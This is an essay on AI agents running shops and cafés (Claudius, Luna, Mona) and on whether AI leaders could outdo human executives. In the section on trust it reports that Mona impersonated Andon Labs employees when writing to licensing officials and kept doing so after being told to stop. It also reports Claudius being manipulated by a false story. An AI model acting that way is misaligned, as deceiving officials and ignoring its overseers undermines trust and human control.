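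Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a 2025 test in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a real shop, little more than a fridge, in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, the startup that Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded. Claudius ordered the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money at first, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The model ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

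Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks by December. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, an ordinary practice of the kind that badly run factories lack. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, with much less success. The chief executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds while cutting discounts. It was the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. If a shopkeeper gets 10% of decisions wrong, a checker with unrelated weaknesses that misses a tenth of those mistakes cuts the error rate to 1%, while a checker that makes the same mistakes leaves it at 10%.

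These businesses were tiny, with total sales of just over $14,000 from seven machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 the company opened a larger business, Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and games. Luna, an agent based on Claude, had $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the goods, set the prices and hired the staff, and it accepted the title of "de facto CEO" in an interview with Sherwood News.

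According to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, after about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, spent a similar amount on AI, and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says Luna was down $62,000, so one of them may have confused the money left with the money lost. Some of the failure was probably Luna's fault, since it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But the founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. If the shop kept half of what customers paid, it would need sales of $15,000 a month to cover that rent, and it was selling about $4,000. A human manager might have failed too, and Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison.

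Luna was a very lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, even when that forced the shop to close. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They also helped with permits and stepped in several times over labour law. Petersson described the business as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), which seems to understate how much people were involved.

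Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done worse. Its agent, Mona, ran at first on Google's Gemini and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an Andon Labs passage quoted by Willison (2026). It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Under Gemini the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to the Israeli site ynet in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, though much of the early spending went on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

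Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordered less, apparently too little. The Vietnamese site Kenh14 (2026) reports in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* that Mona stopped buying pastries and fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and that people who came for lunch walked out. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's takings.

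If Kenh14 is right, Mona made an elementary mistake. If a bun costs 10 kronor and sells for 40, the café should keep adding buns as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 10/40, or 25%. If it stocks ten and throws away four, it spends 100 kronor and takes in 240. The accounts, however, record unsold buns but not customers who never come back.

The agents' failures suggest that skill at separate tasks isn't enough to run a business. Backlund has said that Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that some strategic element may be missing. Other weaknesses may be easier to fix. Anthropic suspects that models trained to be helpful give too much away, and Lukas Petersson says more ruthless models made more profit in tests. Because these agents can't match an ordinary shopkeeper, their results don't show how far AI could exceed the best one.

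### How a leader's time limits a firm

An AI leader with no better judgement than a person could still have a large advantage if human leaders are mainly short of time. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled the firm as a way of sharing knowledge. In his model, work produces both common and rare problems. Each person has to make the effort to learn how to solve them, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn the rare ones. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to a manager. Managers solve what they can and pass the rest further up.

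Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share *F* of them. Each question takes up a fraction *h* of a manager's day, whether or not the manager knows the answer. The number of workers one manager can serve is then

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *F*))

The table uses an *h* of 0.1. The top leader receives only the problems that middle managers couldn't solve.

| | Share of all problems they can solve | Workers one person can serve |
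|---|---|---|
| Workers | 80% | – |
| Middle managers | 95% | 50 |
| Top leader | 99% | 200 |

A firm with 10,000 workers would send 500 questions a day to the top, where one leader can deal with 10. People who know less would decide the other 490, or the questions would go unanswered. Leaders as good as the first are scarce, so the firm would struggle to find 49 more. An AI leader could run 50 copies of itself and deal with all 500 questions. The share of problems solved would rise from about 95% to 99%, and output would rise by about 4%.

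Copying would also remove Garicano's reason for having a hierarchy. A developer pays to train a model once, and every copy has the knowledge. The 10,000 workers could each have an adviser that solves 99% of problems, and the 200 middle managers would have no problems to pass up the hierarchy.

The gain of 4% assumes that all problems are equally valuable. If the rare ones decide whether the firm survives, the gain could be much larger. The model also assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem, but Luna didn't notice its attendance problem until somebody asked. Copies help only when a leader has too many questions to answer. Whether Prussia should fight Austria was a single question, and fifty copies of Bismarck with the same information would presumably have given the same answer.

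### The fully automated firm

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described what a company might look like if AI did every job, including management. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the consequences of its being digital. A company could copy its best engineer for the price of the computing power. Copies could pool what they had learned, and a successful firm could copy itself whole, which is very hard for human firms. Patel expects the chief executive to be the most expensive position. He imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which would study every part of the company and simulate different five-year plans.

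The AI would have to add at least $100 billion every year, which is 4% of the value of a company worth $2.5 trillion. That is plausible if the company's problem is a lack of attention to thousands of connected decisions. It is less plausible if the value has to come from the five-year simulations, because thinking for longer doesn't correct an inaccurate simulator.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar but more general case. They list six advantages of digital minds: faster reading and writing, faster thinking, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying and shared experience. All six grow with computing power. People would also benefit from faster computers, but much less.

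They suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to almost every employee. In a company of 10,000, one 20-minute conversation with each person takes over 3,300 hours, or more than 80 working weeks. A human leader therefore relies on reports that pass through several layers of management. If each of four layers passes on 80% of what matters, 41% reaches the leader. An AI that could talk to employees directly and also read the company's raw records, as in the Amazon example, would have a much better picture of its own organisation than any human leader has had.

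Cost is a problem for Luna and Mona, but probably not for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, Luna's $20,000 bill for five months would be about $1,250 or less after two years. But companies may spend the savings on larger models, especially if their competitors do.

Copies could also learn things that a single leader can't. Suppose one AI runs 1,000 similar shops and tries one strategy in half of them and another in the rest. If luck gives each shop's yearly return a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points (12 × √(2/500)), so a strategy that adds 2 points would probably stand out within a year. Retail chains already run such trials, though their managers don't all follow instructions in the same way. Such trials work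 for pricing and shop layouts but not for foreign policy, since a country has only one at a time. Copying the most successful of many firms, as Patel imagines, is riskier, because if the firms are identical, the best one was just the luckiest.

### Whether groups beat their best member

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played an online game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to vote on each move, with recommendations from a few strong young players. One of these, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, led much of the analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than almost any of its members could have alone, but it still lost to one exceptional person. Its success depended on a few people doing careful analysis and the rest recognising that it was good.

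Psychologists disagree about what makes a group intelligent. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. A group's results were only weakly correlated with the intelligence of its smartest member, and more strongly with how evenly members took turns speaking. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found instead that members' individual intelligence explained most of the difference between groups.

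Groups clearly do lose something by talking. People who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, and Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that a major cause is that only one person can speak at a time. Copies of an AI don't have to wait their turn. But they tend to make the same mistakes, as the Metaculus bots probably did. If each of *n* advisers makes errors with an SD of σ, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates has a variance of

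σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

A very large group of advisers reduces the typical error by 55% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2, but by only 11% when ρ is 0.8. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model, given different instructions, can get the benefits that human groups get from having different specialists.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Adding agents helped little or not at all once a single agent could do about 45% of a task alone. Agents that worked separately and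 unchecked amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a coordinator.

Anthropic also reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. The team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Searching for information is close to an ideal task for such a team, because the assistants can look in different places at once.

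These results fit a limit on teamwork. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in order, *n* agents can finish it at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times faster. If *s* is 10%, a hundred agents are about nine times faster than one, and a million are still less than ten times faster. Forty agents can each study a different possible market, but in a negotiation each offer depends on the reply to the last one. Copies would therefore help an AI most in preparing a strategy and managing many parts of it at once, and less in choosing the central idea. AI's advantage in persuasion was similar, since it came mostly from writing speed.

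### Obstacles that copying doesn't remove

An AI can't hold a BankID, the electronic identity that people in Sweden need for most dealings with companies and officials, so Mona depends on people to identify themselves and sign things. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the shop's staff. These rules keep a person formally in charge, but a director could still sign whatever the AI recommends.

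Lack of trust is harder to overcome. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same with another colleague's name. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists Luna's shop as an AI incident. An AI's lie can damage trust more widely than a human manager's, because anyone who discovers it has reason to distrust every copy of that AI.

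Copies also share weaknesses. In Anthropic's office, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive agent. Claudius then announced that a colleague called Mihir had been elected to the job. A story that fools one copy of Claudius might fool a thousand, though a thousand human shopkeepers wouldn't all believe it. An opponent could search for such a story in advance, much as KataGo's attackers searched for its weaknesses.

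Copies also don't shorten the wait for the results of a long-term plan. Andon Labs plans to run its shop for the full three years of the lease, and it will probably need much of that time to find out whether Luna can attract regular customers.

Rivals can rent the same AI, which would remove much of the advantage one firm could gain over another of similar size. But even if every company used the same model, the largest might gain most from AI leaders, because a good plan, like a good executive, is worth more to a larger company, and working it out may cost a small one just as much. Google, unlike a café, could perhaps justify paying billions for an AI chief executive that thinks about every decision at length.
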